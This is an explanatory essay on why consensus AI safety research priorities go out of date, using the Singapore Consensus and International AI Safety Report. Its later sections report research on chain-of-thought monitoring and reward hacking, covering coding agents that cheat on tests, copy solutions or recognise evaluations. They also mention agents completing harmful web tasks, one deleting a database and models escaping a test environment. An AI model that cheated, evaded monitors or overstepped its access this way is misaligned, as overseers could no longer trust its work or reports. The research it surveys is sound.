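# How consensus AI safety research priorities go out of date when capabilities change quickly

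## Consensus research priorities and what it means for them to go stale

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems trustworthy and limiting the harm they cause. The field doesn't have enough researchers or money to work on all its open problems, so experts from many countries meet from time to time to agree on which problems deserve more of both, and publish a list of these research priorities. Such a list is one kind of consensus document, a report whose content many experts from different institutions or countries have agreed on after drafting and comment. Reaching agreement takes months, and readers may then use the document for a year or more. Meanwhile, AI systems keep changing, and parts of the document go out of date.

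The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is a convenient case because much the same group has published it twice. The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) appeared in May 2025, a few weeks after a conference in Singapore. It sorted technical safety research into three areas: assessing the risks of an AI system, building the system so that it behaves as intended, and controlling it once people are using it. Over the following year, companies released far more AI agents, which act on a computer or the web with little supervision, and attackers used AI models in largely automated cyberattacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, lists the spread of agents and the growth of misuse among the reasons for the update. It also adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which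 covers preparing institutions and infrastructure for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop.

### Who writes these documents, and for whom

Both editions began as a draft that a larger group then commented on. In 2025 a committee of eight scientists, from universities and research institutes in the United States, China, Singapore and Canada, wrote the draft, sent it to everyone at the conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds. The 2026 edition had three lead writers, none of them on the committee. That year's committee of fourteen gave feedback on the text, as did the conference participants, who came from 13 countries. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, of the government AI safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea, and of civil society groups such as the Future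 of Life Institute. They took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency for media and digital industry, are among the writing coordinators.

In 2025 the committee, which does not run new experiments, gathered proposals from existing research agendas, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI safety institute, and kept what a broad range of researchers could accept.

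Most of the intended readers do not do this research themselves. According to the Singapore Conference on AI's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the document should help policymakers, scientists, industry and the public talk to one another, and should lead to more research across borders. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, also aims to increase public and private investment in safety research. A note near the front regroups the priorities by policy area, such as cyber misuse or child safety, so that officials can find the relevant items without reading the technical chapters. The Straits Times' *AI pioneer calls for digital trails and clearer accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes the Consensus as non-binding, meaning that no government or company has to follow it.

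### Assessments of evidence and lists of priorities

The International AI Safety Report is a different kind of consensus document, one that assesses evidence. The UK government announced it at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and then commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the experts who advise the chair. The UK government's notice on the procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), asks the writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allows them to note dissenting views. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of AI and about ways to manage those risks, but makes no specific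 policy recommendations.

The United Nations has since set up a body with a similar task and a wider scope, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, it assesses the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as its risks, outside the military domain. Its members write one report a year, may add shorter briefs on single topics, and keep their analysis "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". According to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, which came out in July 2026, good rules for AI depend on scientific evidence, and that evidence may become firm only after the chance to use it has passed.

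The Singapore Consensus goes beyond those assessments by recommending research based on the evidence. Bengio and colleagues call it an "agenda-focused complement" to the International AI Safety Report, which is one of their main sources. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore committee, and several writers have worked on both the report and the Consensus. This overlap helps findings travel from one document to the next, but it also makes agreement between the three weaker confirmation than it looks.

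An assessment consists mostly of statements of fact, so it goes out of date when the facts change or new ones come in. A list of priorities also contains facts, as reasons for its choices about which problems to include, how much weight to give each, and whether the work is still worth doing. Those choices can become outdated even if every factual statement in the list remains true. The distinction is a little blurred in practice, since the International AI Safety Report, an assessment, also points out gaps in the evidence to guide future research.

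### How a list can reach a funding call

A funding call is a funder's public invitation to propose research on stated topics. Its rules usually cover who may apply, how much money a project can receive, the deadline, and the criteria reviewers use to choose proposals. Government research agencies, charitable foundations and companies all issue calls. Researchers who need the money shape their proposals to fit the topics, so the wording of those topics strongly influences what they propose.

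Priorities can get into the wording of a funding call in several ways. The staff who draft the call may borrow headings from a published list, or cite the list to show their superiors that the topics have wide expert support. Someone who helped to agree the list may later advise the funder or review proposals. Funders' own staff may also have contributed to the list. The contributors to the 2025 Consensus included employees of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public one. None of this proves that a list has influenced any funding. Bengio and colleagues write that they "hope this consensus can inform research funding", but that is an aim. If a funder adopts a list, the topics on it can still be funded after the list is out of date, because a funder cannot easily rewrite a call once applicants have started work on it, and grants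 often run for years.

### Reasoning models, agents and time horizons

Two developments in AI have done much to date recent lists, and a single measure is often used to express how quickly they arrived.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps, sometimes a great many, before it gives a final answer. Those steps require extra computing power each time someone uses the model. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues credit this technique with particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. It gave developers a way to improve results without first training a larger model.

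An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes multi-step actions with tools, under little or no human supervision. It can delete files itself, while a chatbot can give bad advice about deleting them. The Straits Times describes a 2026 incident in which a coding agent with broad access to the systems of PocketOS, a software firm, erased its entire production database. The first Singapore list, by Song and colleagues, already defined agents in its glossary, in words that the 2026 edition repeats exactly, and noted that their growing deployment brought major new risks. Since then, agents have become more numerous and people have allowed them to do more.

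A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a professional an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. A stricter success rate gives the same model a shorter horizon, so figures are comparable only at the same rate. Researchers have mostly measured horizons on software tasks, and Bengio and colleagues caution that benchmarks consistently overstate what agents can do reliably in real work. They reported in the International AI Safety Report that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Even that figure reflects only evidence from before December 2025.

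### Four forms of staleness

A document is stale to the extent that it differs from what its authors would write given current evidence. Usually nobody can check this directly, because nobody goes back and asks them. The Singapore Consensus is a partial exception, because its second edition comes fairly close to showing what the same people would write with another year of evidence. All eight members of the 2025 committee also sat on the 2026 committee, and two of the three lead writers in 2026 had helped to coordinate the writing in 2025. But six committee members were new and many of the participants had changed, so some of the differences between the editions may come from new people rather than new evidence.

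A list of priorities can go stale in four ways:

- A factual premise is no longer true. A document that put the limit for reliable coding agents at ten minutes of human work in early 2025 was out by a factor of about three by the end of the year.
- A problem is missing. The 2025 section on audits and benchmarks has a warning about developers who game safety tests and none about models that recognise a test, which by 2026 had undermined some real evaluations.
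- The order of importance is wrong. Societal resilience was a subsection in 2025 and became one of four main areas in 2026.
- A task is solved or pointless. A new benchmark is of little use if the leading models already score close to the maximum on tasks of that kind.

Tasks that researchers have solved are hard to find in the Singapore editions. The nearest case is child safety, where Bengio and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature and see standards and adoption as the main constraint. They say much the same about labels and watermarks for AI-generated content. But they still ask for research on safeguards that survive when someone modifies an openly released model, so child safety remains partly a research problem.

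### Why the remedies differ

A false premise is the easiest kind of staleness to fix. One person who follows the evidence can correct a figure without reconvening a hundred experts, as long as that person also checks which priorities depended on it. If a call for research specifies tests built around ten-minute tasks, for example, someone has to change the tests as well as the text.

Rereading a list of research priorities will not reveal a problem that is missing from it. Someone has to look for the problem in incident reports, new products and the work of people who were not at the meeting that produced the list, and then describe it well enough for researchers to start on it. An open channel for outside proposals suits this better than a routine for correcting existing text.

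The order of priorities is harder to update because it depends on judgements about how likely and how severe different harms are, and new evidence rarely settles these by itself. Bengio and colleagues found that contributors largely agreed on what the priorities are, but concede that not all of them agreed on how best to rank the objectives. Changing the order therefore requires another slow round of argument among people whose agreement matters. An editor working alone could change it faster, but the result would no longer be a consensus.

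When a research task is solved or pointless, someone has to decide to stop it. Researchers who have built projects and careers on the topic are likely to object, and it is easier to add topics to a list than to remove them. A funder can deal with this by setting, in advance, the conditions for closing a topic. Where the obstacle has become adoption, the money may be better spent on standards, engineering or enforcement, which research calls do not normally fund.

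### Staleness and error

A list of research priorities can be right when it is written and wrong a year later. Going stale in this way differs from containing an error, which is already wrong on the evidence available at the time. For example, Song and colleagues number risk assessment 1, development 2 and control 3 in the 2025 Consensus, but the caption to a diagram of the three areas assigns a filter outside the language model to area 2 and a filter that is part of the system to area 1. Under their numbering, these filters belong in areas 3 and 2 respectively. Careful proofreading would have caught this small mistake, which no advance in AI caused.

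Omissions are harder to classify. If a problem was already visible in April 2025 and nobody at the conference raised it, its absence is an error, and the remedy is a broader group of contributors. The absence of a problem that emerged later is staleness, and the remedy is to revise sooner. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they drafted in English and that their contributors represent only some parts of the world. More frequent editions by the same contributors would repeat any resulting gaps.

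Claims about uncertainty tend to stay accurate longer than predictions. In 2025 Song and colleagues quoted the International AI Safety Report on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, experts agreed that the systems of the time could not cause this, but differed widely on whether it would become likely within several years. New evidence could quickly overturn the claim about what those systems could do, while the claim that experts differ stays accurate for as long as they disagree.

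Harm that occurs after a list is published does not by itself show that the list was stale. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not lead companies to act. A list that already included those mitigations was up to date, and a newer edition would not have prevented the incidents.

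## Where the months go between evidence and publication

The people who produce a consensus document have to stop adding new findings at some date, called the evidence cut-off, or they would never agree on a text. Comment, revision and approval then take weeks or months, and anything researchers discover in the meantime is left out until the next edition, usually about a year away.

Most of these documents go through similar steps. A small group gathers sources and writes a consultation draft. A larger group comments on it in writing and sometimes meets to discuss it. The writers revise the text, someone approves it, and the organisers publish it. Some of these steps mainly remove errors, while others mainly give governments, companies and researchers who did not write the text a reason to trust it. How much any one step adds is hard to measure, because nobody produces a second version without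 it for comparison.

### Gathering sources and writing a draft

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) drew the first Singapore list from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 and 13 research agendas, guidelines and surveys of AI risks. Using existing documents saved a lot of reading, and a topic that several groups have proposed separately is less likely to reflect only one laboratory's interests. It also created work, because the documents defined terms and sorted topics differently. Song, Xue and colleagues added a glossary and said that its definitions applied only to their own document.

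Preparation took longer for the second International AI Safety Report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) planned it from February to July 2025 and used evidence published before December 2025. Planning therefore took six of the ten months before the cut-off, though some of the writing may have overlapped with it. The team consulted widely about scope, then narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Consulting on scope slows the start, but it gives some future users a say in what the report covers. It also helped the team avoid duplicating the UN panel's broader assessment.

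A small group can write a coherent draft much faster than a hundred people can, and commenters find it easier to object to a sentence than to write one from scratch. But commenters mostly respond to what the draft contains. A topic the drafters left out gets in only if someone thinks to propose it, so a gap can survive several rounds of comment.

### Comments, a meeting and revision

Written comments mostly improve accuracy. The 2026 International AI Safety Report went through two rounds of comments. Outside specialists read early drafts, then a consolidated draft went to government-nominated advisers, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Running the rounds one after the other takes longer than running them together, but it lets specialists correct a chapter before everyone else spends time on it. The industry reviewers included staff from OpenAI,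 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who know things about their companies' models that outsiders don't, but who also have an interest in how the report describes those models. It therefore matters that the writers decide which comments to accept.

A meeting adds more legitimacy than accuracy to a list of priorities. Officials who read the Singapore list know that researchers from the United States and China, and from competing companies, met to discuss it and broadly accepted the result. The discussion lasted one day in 2025 and two days in 2026, so it accounts for almost none of the delay. But more than 100 people need advance notice of the date. Fixing it early gives the writers a deadline, but the organisers cannot easily move it when a company releases an important model.

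Diplomatic events set the deadline for some of the other documents. The *International AI Safety Report* appeared in interim form at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and in full in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris that February. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before a UN dialogue on AI governance opened in Geneva, and will write its next annual report for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027. This timing puts the evidence in front of ministers when they meet, but summits aren't scheduled around AI releases. Writing on the full *International AI Safety Report* ended on 5 December 2024. By the time it came out, OpenAI had announced strong results from a new reasoning model, o3, and Bengio had added a late note about it.

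Revision can be quick. The organisers of SCAI, the Singapore conference, met on 26 April 2025 and released the list on 8 May, 12 days later. The next year it took six to ten weeks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) met on 18 and 19 May, and their report is dated July 2026. The extra weeks may be due to the additional work they had taken on, including a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents and draws on what developers said about their own practices.

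The International AI Safety Report shows what a longer revision can achieve. In the eight months between the interim and full versions, the writers made every section more scientifically rigorous, added a discussion of models that anyone can download, and reorganised the text for policymakers, with clearer markers of where evidence was missing. They would probably have done less of this on a faster schedule.

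### Approval and release

Both documents need only light approval, so this step is short. Participants in Singapore contributed as individuals, so their employers did not have to clear the text. The chair is ultimately responsible for the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate advisers, who give only technical feedback, and the UK government agreed that the scientists would write independently. Clearing every sentence with 30 governments would take much longer, and some might press for softer wording. However, governments would find it harder to dismiss wording they had approved, so light approval saves time and protects independence but gives the documents somewhat less political weight.

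Release can add further delay for some readers. The UN panel published its executive summary in six languages but the full report only in English and French, so many officials have just the summary in a language they work in. The Singapore lists appeared on arXiv, where many AI researchers look for new papers, in June 2025 and August 2026, each about a month after its original release.

### Timelines of six documents

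Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has the longest wait between editions. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed it after a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI raised questions too large for a single study, and Stanford accepted the plan in 2014. A standing committee chooses the questions and recruits a new panel every five years to answer the same ones, which lets readers compare answers across decades.

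Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) dates the third report to 10 November 2026 and describes material in it from that summer, including employment data up to June and a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Some of the report's evidence was therefore only about four months old at release.

| Document | Latest evidence | Meeting or event | Published | Time since previous edition |
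|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | 5 December 2024, end of writing | Paris summit, February 2025 | January 2025 | 8 months after the interim report |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | Late April 2025, for the newest references | Expert meeting, 26 April 2025 | 8 May 2025; on arXiv in June | First edition |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Published before December 2025 | India AI Impact Summit, 2026 | 3 February 2026 | About 12 months |
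| UN panel's preliminary report | No date on the panel's web page | Geneva dialogue, 6–7 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | First report |
| Singapore Consensus 2026 | Work published in 2026 | Expert meeting, 18–19 May 2026 | July 2026; on arXiv in August | About 14 months |
| AI100's third report | July 2026, for the Hugging Face incident | Stanford seminar, 18 November 2026 | 10 November 2026 | 5 years |

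The table covers only full reports. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) also published a short Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* on capabilities in October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published one on safeguards in November.

When a document has a clear evidence cut-off, the time from cut-off to publication is much shorter than the time between editions. Faster editing would make the document somewhat more current at publication, but most of the ageing happens afterwards.

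### The age of evidence

Let *c* be the number of months from the evidence cut-off to publication, and *I* the edition interval, the number of months from one full edition to the next. The newest evidence in a document is *c* months old at publication and *c* + *I* months old when the next edition replaces the document. Its age rises steadily in between, so the average age over the life of the edition is *c* + *I*/2.

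The 2025 International AI Safety Report came out a little under two months after its newest evidence, and Bengio and colleagues published the next edition about twelve months later, on 3 February 2026. By then, the 2025 report's newest evidence was about 14 months old. Averaged over the time between the two editions, that evidence was about eight months old. AI100 comes out about four months after its newest evidence, with 60 months between reports. Its newest evidence will therefore be 64 months old when the next report comes out, and will average 34 months old between reports.

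Cutting a month from production lowers the average age by a full month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between editions, but the interval is much longer, so there is more to cut. For the 2025 International AI Safety Report, halving the production time *c* would have lowered the average by less than one month. Halving the interval to six months would have lowered it by about three, but the writers, advisers and reviewers would have had to go through the whole process twice a year.

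The average is calculated as if people consult a document equally often throughout its life. Readers who open it in the first month see newer evidence than the average. A funder who consults it a year later, while drafting a call for proposals, sees older evidence, and grant-making adds further delays.

The delay between a study's publication and the report's also leaves out the time it took to do the study. Researchers have to notice a problem, design a study and run it, often on models that are no longer the latest by the time they finish. A finding published the week before the report's cut-off may therefore describe the situation many months earlier.

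### How delays add up across documents

A consensus document often draws on an earlier one and inherits its cut-off date for evidence. The 2025 Singapore list built on the International AI Safety Report, took its structure from the report's layered approach to safety, and linked its risk assessment chapter to the matching chapter of the report. The evidence it took from the report therefore dated from 5 December 2024 or earlier. That evidence had already aged while the report awaited publication, and it aged further while the Singapore group drafted and revised its own text.

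By 8 May 2025 the inherited evidence was five months old. The next edition came 14 months later, in July 2026, when that evidence was 19 months old. In the formula, *c* is 5 for this material and *I* is 14, so its average age between editions was 12 months. The Singapore writers also added newer sources, some published within days of the meeting, and for those *c* was about two weeks. Both kinds of evidence can appear on the same page, and readers cannot easily tell which claims rest on which.

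Nine of the 14 documents that Song and colleagues started from are dated 2024 or earlier in their reference list, including two from 2021 that were more than three years old when the Singapore list came out. A good description of an unsolved problem can last for years, so an old source does not make a priority stale. Old measurements and old rankings of problems by urgency are a bigger worry.

Another of the 14 was a funder's list, the UK AI Security Institute's research priorities for its Challenge Fund. When funders draw on the Singapore list, some may be reading choices that they or another funder made several months earlier, now supported by more than 100 experts. That support has some value, but it is not independent evidence that the original choices were right.

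The 2026 Singapore edition inherited slightly older evidence than its predecessor did. It again drew on the International AI Safety Report, whose evidence now ended in November 2025, so this material was already at least seven months old in July 2026. If a third edition takes another 14 months, the material will be at least 21 months old by then. As in 2025, the writers added newer work, including results from models released in 2026, so these ages apply only to the evidence taken from the earlier report.

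Some forecasts in the 2026 edition cover a shorter period than the wait for the next edition. According to the report, scientists broadly expect the cyberattack skills of Claude Mythos Preview, an advanced model from Anthropic, to spread to other models and cause disruption "within months". If they are right, the disruption will come before the third edition, and readers in early 2027 will have to find out elsewhere whether the warning came true.

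### From months to doublings

How much 19 months matters depends on how fast AI changes. We can measure this roughly by counting how many times the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, doubles in that period. The 2026 International AI Safety Report gives a time horizon of about half an hour for reliable coding work, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, which implies a doubling about every seven and a half months, or faster.

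*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), from the research organisation METR, estimates that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a shorter doubling time of about four months for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. METR's figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, though it later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%.

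The table below applies the seven-month and four-month rates to the evidence that the first Singapore list inherited.

| Age of the inherited evidence | Seven months per doubling | Four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months, at release | 0.7 doublings, or 1.6 times longer tasks | 1.25 doublings, or 2.4 times |
| 12 months, midway | 1.7 doublings, or 3.3 times | 3 doublings, or 8 times |
| 19 months, at replacement | 2.7 doublings, or 6.6 times | 4.75 doublings, or 27 times |

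The choice of rate matters much more at 19 months than at five, because growth compounds. Suppose the best model at the cut-off could complete one-hour tasks half the time. Nineteen months later, when the next edition replaced the list, the best model could do the same with tasks of about six and a half hours at the slower rate and 27 hours at the faster one. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so at the faster rate the measurements would become unreliable before the 19 months were over.

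These horizons come mostly from software tasks, so they are a poor guide to how quickly capabilities change in, say, persuasion or biology. Someone deciding whether a priority is out of date should use a measure closer to that priority where one exists.

The value of a research priority does not fall in proportion to gains in AI capability, so even a perfect measure of capability would not show how much the priority is still worth. Some priorities lose their value suddenly, as a benchmark does once the leading models pass nearly all of it. Others gain value as AI improves. Song and colleagues expected that checking the identity of AI agents on the web would become more important as agents grew more capable. If they were right, this work was more worth funding after 19 months of progress than when they wrote it down.

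## What reasoning models and agents changed for safety research

Safety research rests on assumptions about how developers build AI systems and how people use them. For example, researchers who test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions assume that it does harm mainly by answering them. When developers start selling a different kind of system, the tests may still give correct results, but they cover less of the risk, and problems that few people had reason to study become urgent. Reasoning models and AI agents upset four such assumptions in little more than a year.

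### From o1-preview to agents

OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and presented results from a successor, o3, on 20 December. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a reasoning model that it claimed performed as well as o1, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell it. People outside the leading American companies could therefore study and alter a strong reasoning model a little over four months after o1-preview appeared.

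OpenAI released the public version of o3 on 16 April 2025, ten days before the first Singapore meeting. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one it had shown in December.

During 2025, companies turned reasoning models into agents. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list examples including Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and Manus, which can search the web, develop software and make purchases online. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of every major general-purpose model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely.

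### Computing power at the time of use

For about a decade, AI systems improved mainly because developers trained them with more computing power, so the size of a training run was a fair guide to what a model could do. The EU's AI Act therefore singles out models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and a US executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶.

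A reasoning model's performance can vary greatly with how much computing power it uses for each answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results for the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong high school mathematicians. GPT-4o, an earlier model that did not reason at length, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. Training explains part of the gap between GPT-4o and o1, but the rise from 74% to 93% came from using more computation on each problem.

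The o3 preview improved similarly on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that test how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The second run used 172 times as much computing power and raised the estimated cost from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained the preview on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize could not tell how much this had helped because it had not tested a version without that training.

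A safety test run on a small budget can miss abilities that a user who spends more could bring out. Testers need ways to estimate what a model would do with more computing power than they can afford, and they need to report how much they used. ARC Prize began to require the cost alongside every score.

The same effect weakens legal thresholds based on training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computing power to produce answers improves a model about as much as multiplying its training compute by 10^0.7, or roughly five. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both legal thresholds, would perform like one trained with about 10^26.8 FLOP, above both, if it used 10,000 times the usual computing power per answer. This is because 10,000 is four factors of ten, which count as 2.8 factors of ten in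 training. The studies behind the rule put the exponent between 0.5 and 1 instead of exactly 0.7, so the equivalent training compute could be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

Ord also explains why this might not happen. Many methods stop improving results beyond a certain amount of computing power, so an older model could not make good use of 10,000 times as much. Developers might also use the extra power during training, for instance to generate better training data, which would make the size of the training run matter again. And a model that needs a lot of computing power per answer is expensive to run, so Ord expected stolen or freely downloadable models to become less dangerous.

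That last expectation has not held up well. DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, trained on R1's outputs, and claimed that the larger of the six matched o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model. This technique, called distillation, transfers some of a large model's gains to one that is cheap to run. In 2026 the experts in Singapore still treated downloadable models as one of the most pressing areas for research.

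Larger training runs still improve models, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so training compute still matters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), legal thresholds still apply to training, and researchers increasingly see them as a useful first screen that cannot work alone. Regulating computing power at the time of use is hard because a rule would then depend on what each user does with a model as well as on the model itself.

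### Reading a model's reasoning

Before reasoning models, researchers studying how a language model had reached an answer could look at the answer or at the model's internal activity, which they can interpret only in part. They could also ask the model to show its steps, but training had pushed those steps, like everything else it wrote, to look helpful and harmless.

Developers can leave a reasoning model's intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, out of the scoring. In July 2025, two months after the first Singapore list, around 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, argued for monitoring the chain of thought. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), describes a second AI system that reads it and flags signs of intended misbehaviour, so that a person can review the action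 or software can block it. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks had often first written something like "Let's hack" in their chain of thought.

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might be informative. First, a Transformer, the usual design for language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks even though they don't need to. Monitoring is more reliable when the task forces the model to write, because a habit can disappear with a change in training. Even on hard tasks, the text may leave out some of the relevant reasoning, and some harmful actions may need very little reasoning.

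A model's written reasoning may also become less informative over time, because rewarding correct answers does not reward clear writing. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained purely by rewarding correct answers. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1 itself, the developers added a reward for staying in one language, which made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

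Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding the reasoning text directly, for example for its style or for avoiding offensive content, can make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers had already taken different approaches. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it could not train o1's chain of thought to comply with its policies or please users if it wanted the text to be useful for monitoring, and it decided to hide the raw text from users. DeepSeek's safety training for R1 scored the reasoning together with the answer. Neither company had much evidence about the long-term effect. Korbak and colleagues do not insist on preserving the text in its current form, because training on the reasoning might also make models safer.

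Researchers first need a way to measure how informative a model's written reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures: legibility (how easily a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains). A general-purpose language model can score both with little compute. But good scores do not prove that a monitor would catch misbehaviour. Showing that requires tests that include actual misbehaviour.

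By July 2026 developers were increasingly using AI systems to oversee other AI systems inside their companies. Bengio and colleagues warned in the second Singapore list that people may struggle to check this oversight. For example, some monitors read another model's chains of thought, so researchers now have to study the monitor as well as the model.

### Rewards that a program can check

Reward hacking means earning the reward in training without doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Before reasoning models, most of the reward came from human judgements of a model's answers, or from a second model trained to imitate those judgements, and a model could learn to get high ratings through flattery. Problems with checkable answers seemed safer, so Guo and colleagues used simple rules that rewarded a correct final answer to a mathematics problem or code that passed a set of tests.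 Their model, R1-Zero, improved its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

It is hard for a model to fake the answer to a mathematics problem when the correct answer is known. Programming tasks give it more opportunities to cheat, because its code runs alongside other files, some of which may contain the solution. In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, and a small model often called the existing reference version instead of writing its own. *Kevin* attributes this to the tasks being too hard for the model, which left cheating as its only way to earn a reward.

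The arithmetic of training makes this worse. In DeepSeek's method, the model tries each problem several times, and training strengthens each attempt according to its advantage:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

An attempt's advantage is (*r* − *m*)/*s*, where *r* is its reward and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per problem. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If eight honest attempts succeed, *m* and *s* are both 0.5, and each success has an advantage of 1. If only one attempt succeeds, by cheating, *m* is 0.0625, *s* is about 0.24, and the advantage is about 3.9. Training therefore strengthens the lone cheat almost four times as much as an honest success on the easier problem.

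Switching to a more capable model reduced the problem in *Kevin* but did not remove it. The stronger model tended to improve only the easy parts of the code and leave the important ones unchanged until the researchers tightened the checks. Better models do not solve the problem in general either, since developers learn most from tasks at the edge of what a model can do. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) selected tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. It found that on hard problems the leading coding agents tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out, though models differ in how often they do this and how far they go.

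*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents copied solutions from a project's version history or from spare copies of the code, both in training and in runs on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The researchers removed these sources and protected the test files. Developers can fix the leaks they know about, but each new environment may contain others. A coding score can therefore mix skill at programming with skill at finding answers, and anyone who uses such scores to judge a risk has to check which they measure.

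Teaching a model good character is another possible defence. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, by giving it character training and then training it on coding tasks that it could cheat on. The final evaluation used tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent cheating. The result may not hold for much larger models, but it weakens the case for relying on general good behaviour instead of fixing faulty rewards.

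Reading the chain of thought helps developers find these faults, but using it this way may make it less useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers repeatedly use what they read to repair their training tasks, they may end up selecting, over several training runs, for models whose reasoning reveals less.

### Systems that act

When models could only write text, researchers could test their safety by sending harmful requests and checking the replies. In OpenAI's 2024 tests, GPT-4o responded safely to 99% of a standard set of harmful prompts.

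*SafeArena* (2025) tests what happens when a model can use websites. It pairs each of 250 harmful tasks with a similar harmless one, so that researchers can tell whether an agent refused a task or lacked the skill to finish it. Agents receive one of four grades: immediate refusal, delayed refusal, failed attempt or completed task. GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful tasks. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's results for conversation because the requests differ, and GPT-4o replied safely to only 71% of OpenAI's harder prompts. Still, the result suggests that good behaviour in conversation carries over poorly to actions on the web.

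Agents sometimes cause harm without any harmful request. For example, a test of whether an agent refuses malicious users would not have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database. Attackers can also hide instructions in the web pages and documents that agents read while they work, a technique called prompt injection.

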